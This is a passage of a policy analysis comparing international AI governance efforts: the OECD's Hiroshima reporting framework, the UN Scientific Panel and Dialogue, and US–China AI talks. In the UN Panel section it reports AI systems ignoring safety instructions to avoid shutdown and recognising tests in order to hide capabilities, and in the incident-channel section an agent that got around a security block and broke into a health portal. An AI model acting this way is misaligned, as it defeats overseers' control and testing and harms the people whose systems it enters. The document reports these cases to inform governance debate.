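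The code is voluntary, and at first outsiders had no organised way to tell who was following it. In the Trento Declaration of March 2024, G7 ministers committed to developing a way to monitor it. They then asked the OECD to design one, as the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) records. The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer, with advice from leading AI developers and others, and launched the Hiroshima reporting framework at the Paris summit in February 2025.

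According to Bogen and colleagues, an organisation can report only if it is in a country that belongs to the OECD or GPAI, or that has adhered to the OECD's Principles. China meets none of these conditions, so Chinese developers cannot report. The G7 has also gathered 57 countries into a Friends Group that supports the process, but organisations in 13 of them, including Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, were ineligible or not clearly eligible.

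The original questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections. The first two covered how an organisation finds and manages risks, including how it secures its systems. The other five covered published information, internal governance and incidents, the labelling of AI-generated content, safety research, and efforts to spread the benefits of AI.

The organisation attests that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge, and the OECD publishes them in full under the organisation's name. Before publication, OECD staff check only that the organisation is in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, which sets the rules for the framework's second version, states that staff "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions".

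Organisations have to report again at least every 12 months. If one doesn't, or if its report is inaccurate, the only penalty is that the OECD may remove it from the list of participants. If a company claimed to test whether each of its models could help with biological weapons but skipped the test when a release was late, the OECD would find out only if an employee, a journalist or a rival exposed it.

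### What the first reports contained

The OECD's public register lists 25 reports from 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI filed reports, as did a South Korean preparatory school and a consultancy with a handful of staff. Nine of the 25 came from Japan, where the process began.

The OECD published its analysis that September, based on 20 of the organisations. The OECD (2025) reported that many of them were developing more sophisticated ways to find and reduce risks, such as adversarial testing, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Some also used AI tools to study how their models behaved. Larger technology firms tended to be further ahead, and few other organisations used watermarks to identify AI-generated content. The OECD announced that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure, though it relied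 on the developers' own written accounts.

Bogen and colleagues read 24 of the reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed others, and were less impressed. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. They were hard to compare because some covered a whole company and others mixed company policy with details of particular models. Many questions were about whether an organisation did something, so organisations often confirmed that they had a policy but gave little detail about it. Most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. They described safety tests but rarely gave error rates or results.

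The largest developers could have answered in the most detail, but some of them mainly sent readers to documents they had already published. A company can change those pages after it files, and then nobody can compare one year with the next. Even organisations that had helped to design the framework were reluctant to use it: fewer than half of the 17 on its task force filed a report. (Amazon, Google and Microsoft give money to Brookings, which published the study, and one of its authors has since joined Amazon's cloud business. If that had any effect, it would more likely have softened the criticism.)

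*Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, makes the more basic criticism that a company could describe its process for managing risk without naming any of the risks it faced. It recommends that frameworks ask companies for both the risks and the measures that address each one.

Bogen and colleagues did find that filling in the questionnaire had some benefit inside the organisations. It can show a company which risks nobody is responsible for, and it gives safety staff a reason to get answers from other departments. This benefit doesn't depend on anyone checking the report, but it is probably smallest at the companies building frontier models, because they already have large safety teams.

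### Version 2.0: who promised to report, and who did

The OECD launched a simpler version of the framework on 28 May 2026. It wanted more small and medium-sized firms to take part, so it wrote different questions for model developers, application developers and companies that use AI (OECD, 2026). Several questions now combine tick boxes with space for an explanation, so readers can count how many organisations report a given practice. The OECD also added questions about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

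More than 50 organisations had pledged to complete a report using the new version, and about 20 had done so by the end of November 2026. The table compares the pledges with the register for nine companies that develop large general-purpose models or invest heavily in them.

| Company | Reported in 2025 | Pledged in May 2026 | Reported by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
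| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cohere | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mistral AI | No | Yes | No |
| Meta | No | No | No |
| xAI | No | No | No |

(Archived copies of the OECD's lists leave a gap where Google's name would stand, which is why its last two entries are only probable.)

The pledges did not reliably predict which companies would file. Anthropic filed without having pledged, while Amazon and Mistral had pledged but not yet filed. Amazon's only report dated from October 2025, so it had also passed the 12-month limit. Both companies can still be included in the OECD's next analysis, whose deadline has moved from 1 September to 15 January 2027. Meta and xAI never pledged, and a voluntary framework offers no way to make them report.

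The register lists 35 reports from 2026, ten more than in all of 2025. Ten of the 35 came from France, which had produced none the year before and held the G7 presidency in 2026. As with the summits, the host seems to make a difference. The French newcomers include RATP, which runs the Paris metro, and a marketplace for freelancers. Their reports may help similar firms, but they add little information about severe risk, which depends on what a few large developers do.

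The new questions have produced firmer numbers. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* finds that 26 of the first 31 organisations to report build or deploy agents. Twenty of the 26 described specific ways of identifying the risks, but only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools an agent can use and the data it can reach, and not just the model. The finding is useful because an agent with access to a company's network can do damage that the same model could not do in a chat window. The figures still show only what organisations chose to report.

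The framework also overlaps with European law. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, compared version 2.0 with the AI Act and its code of practice. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* reports that 80% of the questions touch on matters the EU rules cover, and that 58% of those, or a little under half of all the questions, match the rules strongly or in part. A company that has done the work for the EU can therefore reuse much of it in its Hiroshima report, which makes some of the answers public. But the more companies do this, the harder it is to credit the G7 with the practices they describe, since EU law may have required them already.

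### Silence at Évian

G7 leaders met at Évian in France from 15 to 17 June 2026, less than three weeks after the launch of version 2.0. The heads of several AI companies joined them. The leaders adopted nine declarations, and Tanner and colleagues noted that none of them mentioned the Hiroshima process. The leaders did discuss how to share information about AI incidents, and they agreed on measures to protect children online, including having chatbots adapt their language to a child's age.

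The G7's *Leaders Statement for a More Balanced, Durable, Resilient Growth* (2026) cited "the rapid advancement of capabilities of frontier artificial intelligence models" as the reason for a request to finance ministers and central bank governors, but left out the process that the G7 had created for advanced AI.

The omission may be innocent, since the OECD already has its instructions and leaders don't usually mention work that is going smoothly. But companies file reports mainly for reputation, and they gain less of it when heads of government don't appear to be paying attention. Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial* (Hiroshima AI is still looking for speakers to become a world standard) called the first year's results modest. Bogen and colleagues' survey reached people already interested in AI, and about half of them knew of the framework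 but didn't know much about it.

### Can a small group do the job without China?

China and most other countries belong to neither the OECD nor the G7. Supporters argue that smaller groups agree sooner and that others can join later. The G7 finished its code of conduct five months after launching the Hiroshima process, and China joined in when the G20 used the OECD's Principles.

But only broad principles reached China this way. The reporting framework can't do the same, because Chinese developers can't file reports under it. At least one, Zhipu.ai, might want to, since it signed the Seoul commitments. The OECD could open the framework to Chinese developers. It could even more easily admit the friendly countries that the framework now leaves out, as Bogen and colleagues recommend.

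Small groups don't always agree faster than large ones. The United States held up the plan for an AI panel in 2019, and the G7 split again over the Paris summit's statement. The Hiroshima process took less time to agree on a code than to produce the first company reports, which came out in spring 2025, about 18 months after the code.

China's absence matters more for some tasks than for others. The United States has most of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so a group that includes it can learn a lot about how frontier developers manage risk. The group would find it much harder to get those developers to hold back a dangerous model. An American company asked to stop can answer that its Chinese competitors have promised the G7 nothing, and the US government may agree.

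### The OECD and G7 on the four tests

| | Were the builders there? | Was severe risk on the agenda? | Did anyone promise something specific? | Did they do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | The United States was; China only through the G20's version | Barely, though the 2024 revision covers shutting down harmful systems | No | Nothing to judge, though lawmakers borrowed the definition |
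| Global Partnership on AI, to 2024 | The United States was, but not China | Not as a main subject | No; members disagreed about its job | It produced little of use before the merger |
| Hiroshima code and reports | Most leading Western developers, but not Meta or xAI; Chinese companies cannot file | Yes in the code, but companies could report without naming their risks | A yearly report, but no limit on any model | Partly: about 16 of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 had done so again by November 2026 |

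For the Hiroshima process, the last column records only whether reports arrived, because nobody knows how many are accurate. Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies state which parts of a report an independent auditor has examined, when, and what the auditor found. The OECD could ask for this without hiring its own inspectors.

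## The case for the United Nations

The OECD and the G7 leave out most of the world. The United Nations has 193 member states, and its supporters argue that no smaller group has the right to make rules for a technology that could harm people in all 193.

The first argument for the United Nations is that the risks of AI extend well beyond the countries that build it. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) says that countries in the global South are more exposed to misuse of AI because they have less capacity to limit the damage. Language adds to their exposure, since models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. The Panel gives the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa, which might run through mobile money services in local languages. A safety team in San Francisco could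 easily fail to test for such a scam.

The same countries have little say. The Panel cites a count by the UN's trade and development agency, which found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI. *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology, says that countries with advanced AI industries have largely shaped the existing rules, while those most exposed to the consequences have had the least influence.

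There are two objections to rules made by a few countries. The first is that people should have some say over dangers that others impose on them. The second, which also applies to the summits, is that governments left out of the talks may not enforce the rules, and a developer needs only one such country to escape them. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the Panel with Yoshua Bengio, argued in an interview with Kawamori, in *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'*, that no country can deal with AI alone and that the UN is the body that could. "Now the question is, will its Member States move?" she added.

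Supporters also consider the alternatives incomplete. The Panel lists the AI summits, the annual conference in Shanghai, the OECD's partnership and several others, and calls each of them "thematic, partial and ad hoc". It describes a UN platform as "one promising option" for a continuous discussion open to every state, alongside the existing forums. But the Panel assumed from the start that the UN is the foremost global forum for cross-border risks of this size, so its endorsement doesn't test the case for the UN.

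### How the Panel and the Dialogue came about

*Governing AI for Humanity*, the report of the UN's 2023–2024 High-Level Advisory Body on AI, recommended a scientific panel. In September 2024, member states agreed to create both the Panel and the Dialogue, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. They did so in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology annexed to the much broader Pact for the Future.

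Settling how the two bodies would work took almost another year. Costa Rica and Spain led the talks, which began with an informal meeting in January 2025 and had reached the fifth reading of the draft by 12 May, according to the timetable in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*. The UN General Assembly adopted the final text, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (resolution 79/325), without a vote on 26 August 2025.

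All 193 UN member states agreed on the rules for one panel and an annual Dialogue of up to two days, and barred both from discussing military AI. This is much narrower than the consensus on how to govern AI that *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger* (Rahimi-Midani, 2025) described. Under the resolution, the Dialogue is meant to discuss cooperation, with the aim of helping AI serve the UN's development goals and narrowing the digital divide. "Safe, secure and trustworthy" AI is the first of its seven listed subjects, but the resolution doesn't mention severe risk.

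The resolution provided no new money either. It asked the Secretary-General to support both bodies "within existing resources" and invited donations. On 1 July 2026, the Secretary-General, António Guterres, complained to the press that member states do not always pay their dues in full or on time, and that the old rules had made the UN return money it had never received. The General Assembly had changed those rules on a trial basis the day before. The Global Partnership on AI similarly depended on goodwill and donations, and it struggled to keep its staff.

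### Who sits on the Panel, and what they may discuss

More than 2,600 candidates answered the UN's open call for the Panel. Guterres recommended 40, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees may not serve. The 40 members come from 37 countries. The United States, China and Germany have two each, while Russia, Iran, Israel and Saint Kitts and Nevis have one each. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, so neither the US nor the Chinese government has a formal representative.

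Members must produce a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report every year and may add shorter briefs on particular themes. Because of the ban on military subjects, the Panel's work on severe risk left out autonomous weapons altogether, along with the military side of chemical and biological misuse. Its remit would therefore cover a terrorist group that used AI to design a pathogen, but not an army that did the same.

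The Panel produced its first report quickly. It held its first meeting on 3 March, and Ressa told reporters that the members wrote the text together in about a month and a half. The report includes figures up to May 2026.

### What the Panel found on severe risk

The Panel warned that the gap between what AI can do and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It gave most detail on loss of control. Scientists can't guarantee that an AI agent will follow its instructions, and evidence is growing that agents sometimes break them. In laboratory tests, systems have ignored safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested, and a model that detects a test could hide what it can do. That would undermine the tests governments and companies rely on, and the Panel concluded that current oversight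 can't reliably detect it.

AI's growing role in AI research adds to the concern. On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, agents beat human researchers at tasks of up to two hours, though their success rate fell on eight-hour tasks. The Panel noted that models had since improved and called these results a lower bound. Developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code. Some forecasters expect AI's role in research to speed up progress. The Panel thinks it also makes loss of control more likely, because people would find it harder to control systems that might outsmart them.

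The evidence on misuse is strongest for cyberattacks. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used to fix 20 to 30 security bugs a month. In April 2026, it fixed 423 with the help of advanced models. The same skill would help an attacker find bugs that nobody has fixed. The Panel was less certain about biology. It found that AI is steadily lowering the expertise needed to make and release engineered biological agents, but that scientists poorly understand the size of the risk and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic.

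The Panel also pointed out that companies design most of the safety tests for their own models and set their own danger thresholds. Without independent testing like that for medicines and aircraft, the public's assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Governments face what the Panel calls an evidence dilemma, because acting now may mean relying on thin evidence, while better evidence may come too late.

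Little of this was new to specialists. For both the point about goodwill and the evidence dilemma, the Panel cites the Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs, so the agreement between the two reports is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent reports would be. The UN report was, however, the first in which scientists from the United States, China, Russia and Iran, among others, told every government through the UN that nobody can guarantee control of these systems.

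The Panel's next publications may not add much on severe risk. As examples of possible themes for its briefs, the Panel has named AI and the environment, child safety, the effectiveness of governance measures, and uses of AI in fields such as space and finance. Severe risk was not among them, though the Panel can add other themes.

### Why the co-chairs made no recommendations

At the briefing in July, an Al Jazeera reporter asked why the Panel had not proposed an international body to examine models before their release. The question came just after the US government let Anthropic restore two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which an export-control order had forced the company to disable worldwide for 18 days. Bengio answered that recommendations were not the Panel's role and would politicise its work. Ressa said this restraint made the report usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

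A reporter from AFP, the French news agency, then cited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN-backed body that assesses climate science, as a precedent. She said it had been describing the problem for decades and that this hadn't worked. Bengio replied that facts and preferences are different and that mixing them undermines the facts. He pointed to the political wrangling over the climate panel's summaries. People with experience of such bodies, he said, had advised the Panel to keep the two apart and leave policy to the Dialogue. United Nations University (2025) gives similar advice to scientific panels in general, though it also wants their findings to be directly useful to decision-makers.

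The Panel has found it difficult to avoid making recommendations. It wrote that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and it called for rules on liability, oversight and incident reporting that would keep society from building systems "with a potential for catastrophic harm". These are effectively recommendations, but they are too general to require any government to change a policy. The Panel has therefore taken on some of the political risk of giving advice without giving any that a minister could act on.

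### Is the Panel independent?

A week after the report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, argued that the Panel had asked the public to trust it without showing why it should. Their complaint is about procedure, and they say plainly that they have no evidence of capture. (Dignum sat on the advisory body that proposed the Panel, so she is hardly an opponent of the idea.)

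Part of the complaint is about money. The Panel named its donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. It did not disclose the amounts or any conditions attached to them, and it did not publish its members' financial and professional interests. Resolution 79/325 requires members to disclose conflicts of interest throughout their term, but it doesn't require anyone to publish those disclosures. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database.

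Tucker and colleagues also ask whether governments can filter what the Panel writes, as they do when they approve the climate panel's summary line by line. The resolution gives states no right to approve the text, and the Panel states that it had full discretion over the contents. Governments can still influence the Panel, because they appoint its members and can decide in a later review whether it continues. The Panel's secretariat sits in a UN office that has its own policy aims, and Tucker and colleagues want a firewall between the two.

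The most telling criticism is that the Panel warned against relying on developers to assess themselves, yet drew heavily on benchmark scores and other material that developers or organisations close to them had produced. Its account of Mythos, for example, cites Anthropic's announcement. The Panel may have had little choice, because outsiders often can't get the data, but it could have told readers how far it trusted each source. Tucker and colleagues recommend a published method for this, with standard terms for degrees of confidence and a record of where members disagreed.

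They also question why the report gives frontier AI and catastrophic risk more prominence than the harm existing systems already do, and note that this emphasis matches the research interests of some prominent members. A published method would help address this concern too. Still, much of the report covers other subjects, including jobs, languages and children's rights, so the charge of imbalance seems overstated.

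Complete insulation from governments would weaken the Panel's political legitimacy. Oweke, a former negotiator on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the Panel has to balance independence and expertise with that legitimacy. Governments are more likely to accept findings from a body they helped to create, but their role in creating it is also the reason to doubt its independence.

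### The first Dialogue

The UN Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, more than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and representatives of more than 1,000 organisations from outside government. The EU's diplomatic service gives higher figures, more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants, in EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026). Every member state had a seat, but on the lower count about 30 sent no delegation. Far more governments still took part than at any of the AI summits.

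Two ambassadors to the UN, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, chaired the meeting. Tammsaar hoped it would be AI's "San Francisco moment", a reference to the city where governments signed the UN Charter in 1945. The programme had four themes:

- the opportunities and implications of AI
- the divide between countries that have AI capacity and those that don't
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
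- human rights and human oversight

Guterres opened the session with a renewed call for controls on autonomous weapons, a subject that the Dialogue's founding resolution had ruled out.

Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, spoke for the United States. Tanner and colleagues report that she stressed adoption, growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. Severe risk is not among the themes they list.

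Roberto Viola, a senior European Commission official, spoke for the EU and its member states. In his speech, which the EU's diplomatic service published as EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), he warned of a race to the bottom in which developers pursue technical advances at any cost, and said that the political debate on AI was outpacing the evidence. He wanted the Panel to supply a factual baseline, free from outside pressure. Viola also said that recent developments in frontier AI had shown that governments need to share information quickly and prepare across borders. But the dangers he named were mostly more immediate, such as harm to children, attacks on power grids and the loss of income for artists and journalists. He mentioned biotechnology only as an opportunity. He proposed to judge the meeting by standards that almost any meeting would meet, namely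 the clarity it brought and participants' willingness to keep working together.

In their summary, López and Tammsaar found four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

1. AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh the opportunities against the risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Gaps in computing power, data and skills still decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so they need investment and cooperation.
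3. Human rights matter throughout the life of an AI system, and children in particular need protection from harm.
4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to work on it.

None of the co-chairs' four points of emerging agreement mentions frontier AI or loss of control. The co-chairs probably kept to what few delegations would dispute. Lack of time is an unlikely explanation, since the session recorded in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3* spent nearly three hours on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The omission is not surprising, because governments had ranked help with skills and equipment above safety in the consultation beforehand. The list leaves out the Panel's most serious warning, although it had gone to every government a week earlier.

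### No power to decide, and one more meeting

The resolution makes the Dialogue a place to discuss AI and share experience. The only text it requires is a summary, which the two co-chairs draft themselves, so no government has formally endorsed the four areas of convergence or is obliged to act on them.

Six months before the meeting, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had proposed a more ambitious agenda of six results for the first two sessions, starting with a global framework for evaluating frontier AI. The second session would have to produce nearly all of them. The paper also warned against spending the two days on scripted national statements. At a Brookings event in July, several specialists saw the Geneva meeting as the first real chance for governments of the global South to shape the direction of AI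 governance, while others found the discussion abstract.

The General Assembly has authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs have a harder task than López and Tammsaar had, because they must hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings on priority areas", to feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. This is the closest the resolution comes to a negotiation. The General Assembly may decide on the future of both bodies during that review, in the session that opens in September 2027. The Panel members' terms last until 2029, so if the Dialogue is not renewed, they could still have annual reports to present after it has ended.

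Over 500 of the written submissions to the first Dialogue asked for the process to continue. But the UN is changing its Secretary-General, and Guterres's successor may not share his interest in AI.

### Is a common record of evidence a result?

Supporters of the UN reply that it has already produced what governments need before they can agree on what to do, a shared account of the facts. Mila, the research institute in Quebec that Bengio founded, reports that the co-chairs presented their findings as a common baseline for all governments, including those of countries where nobody develops AI. Ressa told reporters that differences between nations had not been the hardest part of the work, because scientists from every region had looked at the same evidence and reached the same conclusions. Guterres said at the launch that "we can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026).

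Ressa went further and called the report the minimum on which all 40 members agreed. The report itself describes only "a broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. A diplomat could cite that caveat to dispute a particular finding, especially as readers can't see where the members differed.

Critics have a more basic doubt about whether ignorance was ever the obstacle. Manushya Foundation (2026), a campaign group, said in its response to the report that the problem was "never a lack of evidence, but a lack of political will". That is persuasive for the United States and China, whose governments can question their own developers and don't need the Panel's 40 volunteers to tell them what frontier models can do. It is much less persuasive for other countries. The Panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models.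 Without a shared report, their governments would often have to rely on the word of a foreign company or government, so the Panel gives them an assessment they couldn't easily have produced alone.

A few signs suggest that the evidence is already having an effect. Viola built much of the EU's speech around the Panel, and several people at the Brookings event credited the Panel's report with moving the UN's discussion beyond capacity-building and into safety. So far, though, the common record has informed most governments without changing what they do.

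### AI for Good

The International Telecommunication Union runs the UN's other large AI meeting, the AI for Good Global Summit, with about 50 UN bodies and the Swiss government. The 2026 summit opened in Geneva on the second day of the Dialogue. The summit is much larger and more practical than the Dialogue. In 2025 it drew more than ten thousand participants from around 170 countries and included its own governance meeting, according to the *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025).

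The 2026 AI for Good programme covered the security of AI agents, deepfakes, energy demand and ways of testing models. At the summit, a Chinese government research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their tools for evaluating large models. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) also launched a commission of heads of state and company executives, whose first priority is the 2.2 billion people without internet access. AI for Good's main value for addressing severe risk is probably technical. The ITU sets international standards for communications technology, and if engineers agree there on how to test a model, governments could later use that method.

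### The United Nations on the four tests

| | Were the builders there? | Was severe risk on the agenda? | Did anyone promise something specific? | Did they do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel | Two American and two Chinese members, in a personal capacity | Yes, except for military uses | Not its job; it had to produce an assessment | Yes: the first report came out on time, and the EU used it |
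| UN Dialogue | Every state had a seat and companies could attend; the United States sent an adviser | Partly: a session on safety, but nothing on loss of control in the four areas of agreement | No | Nothing to judge |
| AI for Good | Companies and governments, among thousands of others | Partly: testing and the security of agents, among many subjects | An invitation to pool testing tools, with no commitment to do so | Too early to tell |

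The Dialogue's row in the table could change after the New York meeting. If governments included severe risk in their "common understandings", even in a single sentence, it would be the first time a text agreed by states had included the Panel's warning. One large country could probably block this by objecting, because the consultations are meant to end in agreement.

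## The case for direct talks between the United States and China

Direct talks between the United States and China require only two governments to agree, whereas a single large country could probably block a common text at the UN. American and Chinese companies build most frontier systems, and the two countries hold about nine-tenths of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. If both governments restricted a dangerous kind of model, few developers anywhere could still build it. A hundred governments without frontier companies could not achieve this by signing a declaration, because they have no developers of such models to restrain.

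Direct talks could also remove an excuse that weakens the G7. Until both governments act, developers in each country can say that their competitors in the other have promised nothing. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks getting both to act would be hard. He said the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

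The United States has bargained with a rival over a shared danger before. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton recalled that it worked with the Soviet Union to prevent nuclear war because neither country wanted one, and he argued that no country wants AI to take over either. 陈 (2026) quoted him in *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (A turning point for AI between China and the United States?), a report for Chinese state television. The comparison is limited because both sides in the Cold War knew what a nuclear war would do, while governments today still disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI.

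### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI after their meeting in San Francisco in 2023. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and discussed the risks of AI and its global governance. 陈 lists these subjects but does not mention an agreement.

In November 2024 the two presidents met in Lima and affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly, which is too vague for anyone to break. The nuclear statement is much clearer, but it probably required neither side to give up much, and outsiders can't check it because neither country lets foreigners inspect the systems that control its nuclear weapons.

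The Geneva talks seem to have lapsed after that. In May 2026 Donald Trump visited Beijing, where he and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI, as their countries had first done two years earlier. Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September. China's commerce ministry called this the two sides' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), whereas the Geneva meeting had been devoted to AI.

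### The incident channel

During Xi's visit to Washington that week, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. They announced this in separate texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and promised the next exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026". The White House said the leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but the term does not appear in the Chinese text. The two texts were otherwise nearly identical, and in both the dialogue's purpose was to exchange views on risks and benefits.

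InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) (The US and China agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents) pointed out that the announcement did not make clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share, and that it gave no starting date. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told Chinese television that he understood the channel was already running. Six weeks later, Bessent still spoke only of an agreement to establish it.

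Experts who spoke to VOA described what a working channel between the two governments would need. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first have to make its large AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and assign technical staff to handle the messages. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said that both leaders should be told quickly if an incident involved the systems that control nuclear weapons.

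A recent case shows why the first step matters most. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent collecting Australian medical data got around a security block and broke into a government health portal. According to 陈, OpenAI noticed the breach only during a review in August and emailed the Australian authorities on 10 September. Governments could not have used a direct channel to warn each other until OpenAI had discovered the breach and told someone.

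People often compare the channel between the United States and China with the hotline between Moscow and Washington, which was a telegraph link. The Soviet and U.S. governments signed the hotline agreement in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and the link opened in August. The hotline's task was easier, because a leader who wanted to send a message already knew there was a crisis.

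In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the China–US AI dialogue discuss next?", 2026), Gilad Abiri argues that even a perfect channel between the two governments would be used only after something had gone wrong. He wants their next talks to cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

### November 2026

Bessent seemed to want something similar. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November he said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, though such an exchange would fall well short of requiring these practices.

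Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This agreement covers far more than the nuclear statement of 2024. But it does not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

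Xinhua, China's state news agency, gave a different account. It reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and ensure that it "remains under human control". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both versions. Xi's statement covers all AI but sets no rule for armed forces. Bessent's does set one, but it requires only that a person be "involved", which is a weaker standard than control because an officer could meet it by approving a machine's list of targets without reading it.

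Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought it good to have at least minimal limits on AI. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI* (Trump: I discussed AI with President Xi). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how their understanding on military AI would work.

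An incident CNN reported in September shows what the understanding would have to cover. American forces were preparing to stop and board a merchant ship because intelligence indicated that it carried nuclear material. An officer looked again and found that an analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo. A human was involved throughout, yet the mistake nearly caused a confrontation at sea. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever AI recommends. He said China's army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its opponents, and that this same need for speed makes such reliance likely.

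The dialogue was due to resume after the leaders' meeting. The two sides had confirmed 27 November as the date and were preparing for it through their trade consultations, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (The China–US AI dialogue takes the stage).

### How unofficial talks work

Experts from the two countries also meet without their governments. Diplomats call these talks Track 2, or Track 1.5 when officials attend in a private capacity. Research institutes, universities and charities usually convene them. AI Safety Connect, for example, holds a meeting every six months, alternating between the AI summits and the UN General Assembly. It runs closed scientific discussions alongside public panels.

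Participants in unofficial talks can speak more freely because nothing they say commits anyone. If a Chinese official told an American counterpart that Chinese models were hard to control, the Americans could use the admission in the next negotiation. A Chinese professor could say the same in a closed meeting without making a concession on the government's behalf. Many such meetings follow the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not who said it.

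Ideas from unofficial talks reach governments when participants brief officials at home or publish a joint statement whose wording a ministry can borrow. Some participants also take official roles later. Governments use the meetings to send messages too. On 12 November 2026, American party figures and business people met Chinese officials and academics in Beijing, according to Anews' *China, US hold political dialogue as Xi set to host Trump* (2026). China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, met the Americans the next day and urged more cooperation on AI, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (China again calls on the US to increase AI cooperation, 2026). With that many officials in the room, participants lose some of the freedom that makes unofficial talks useful.

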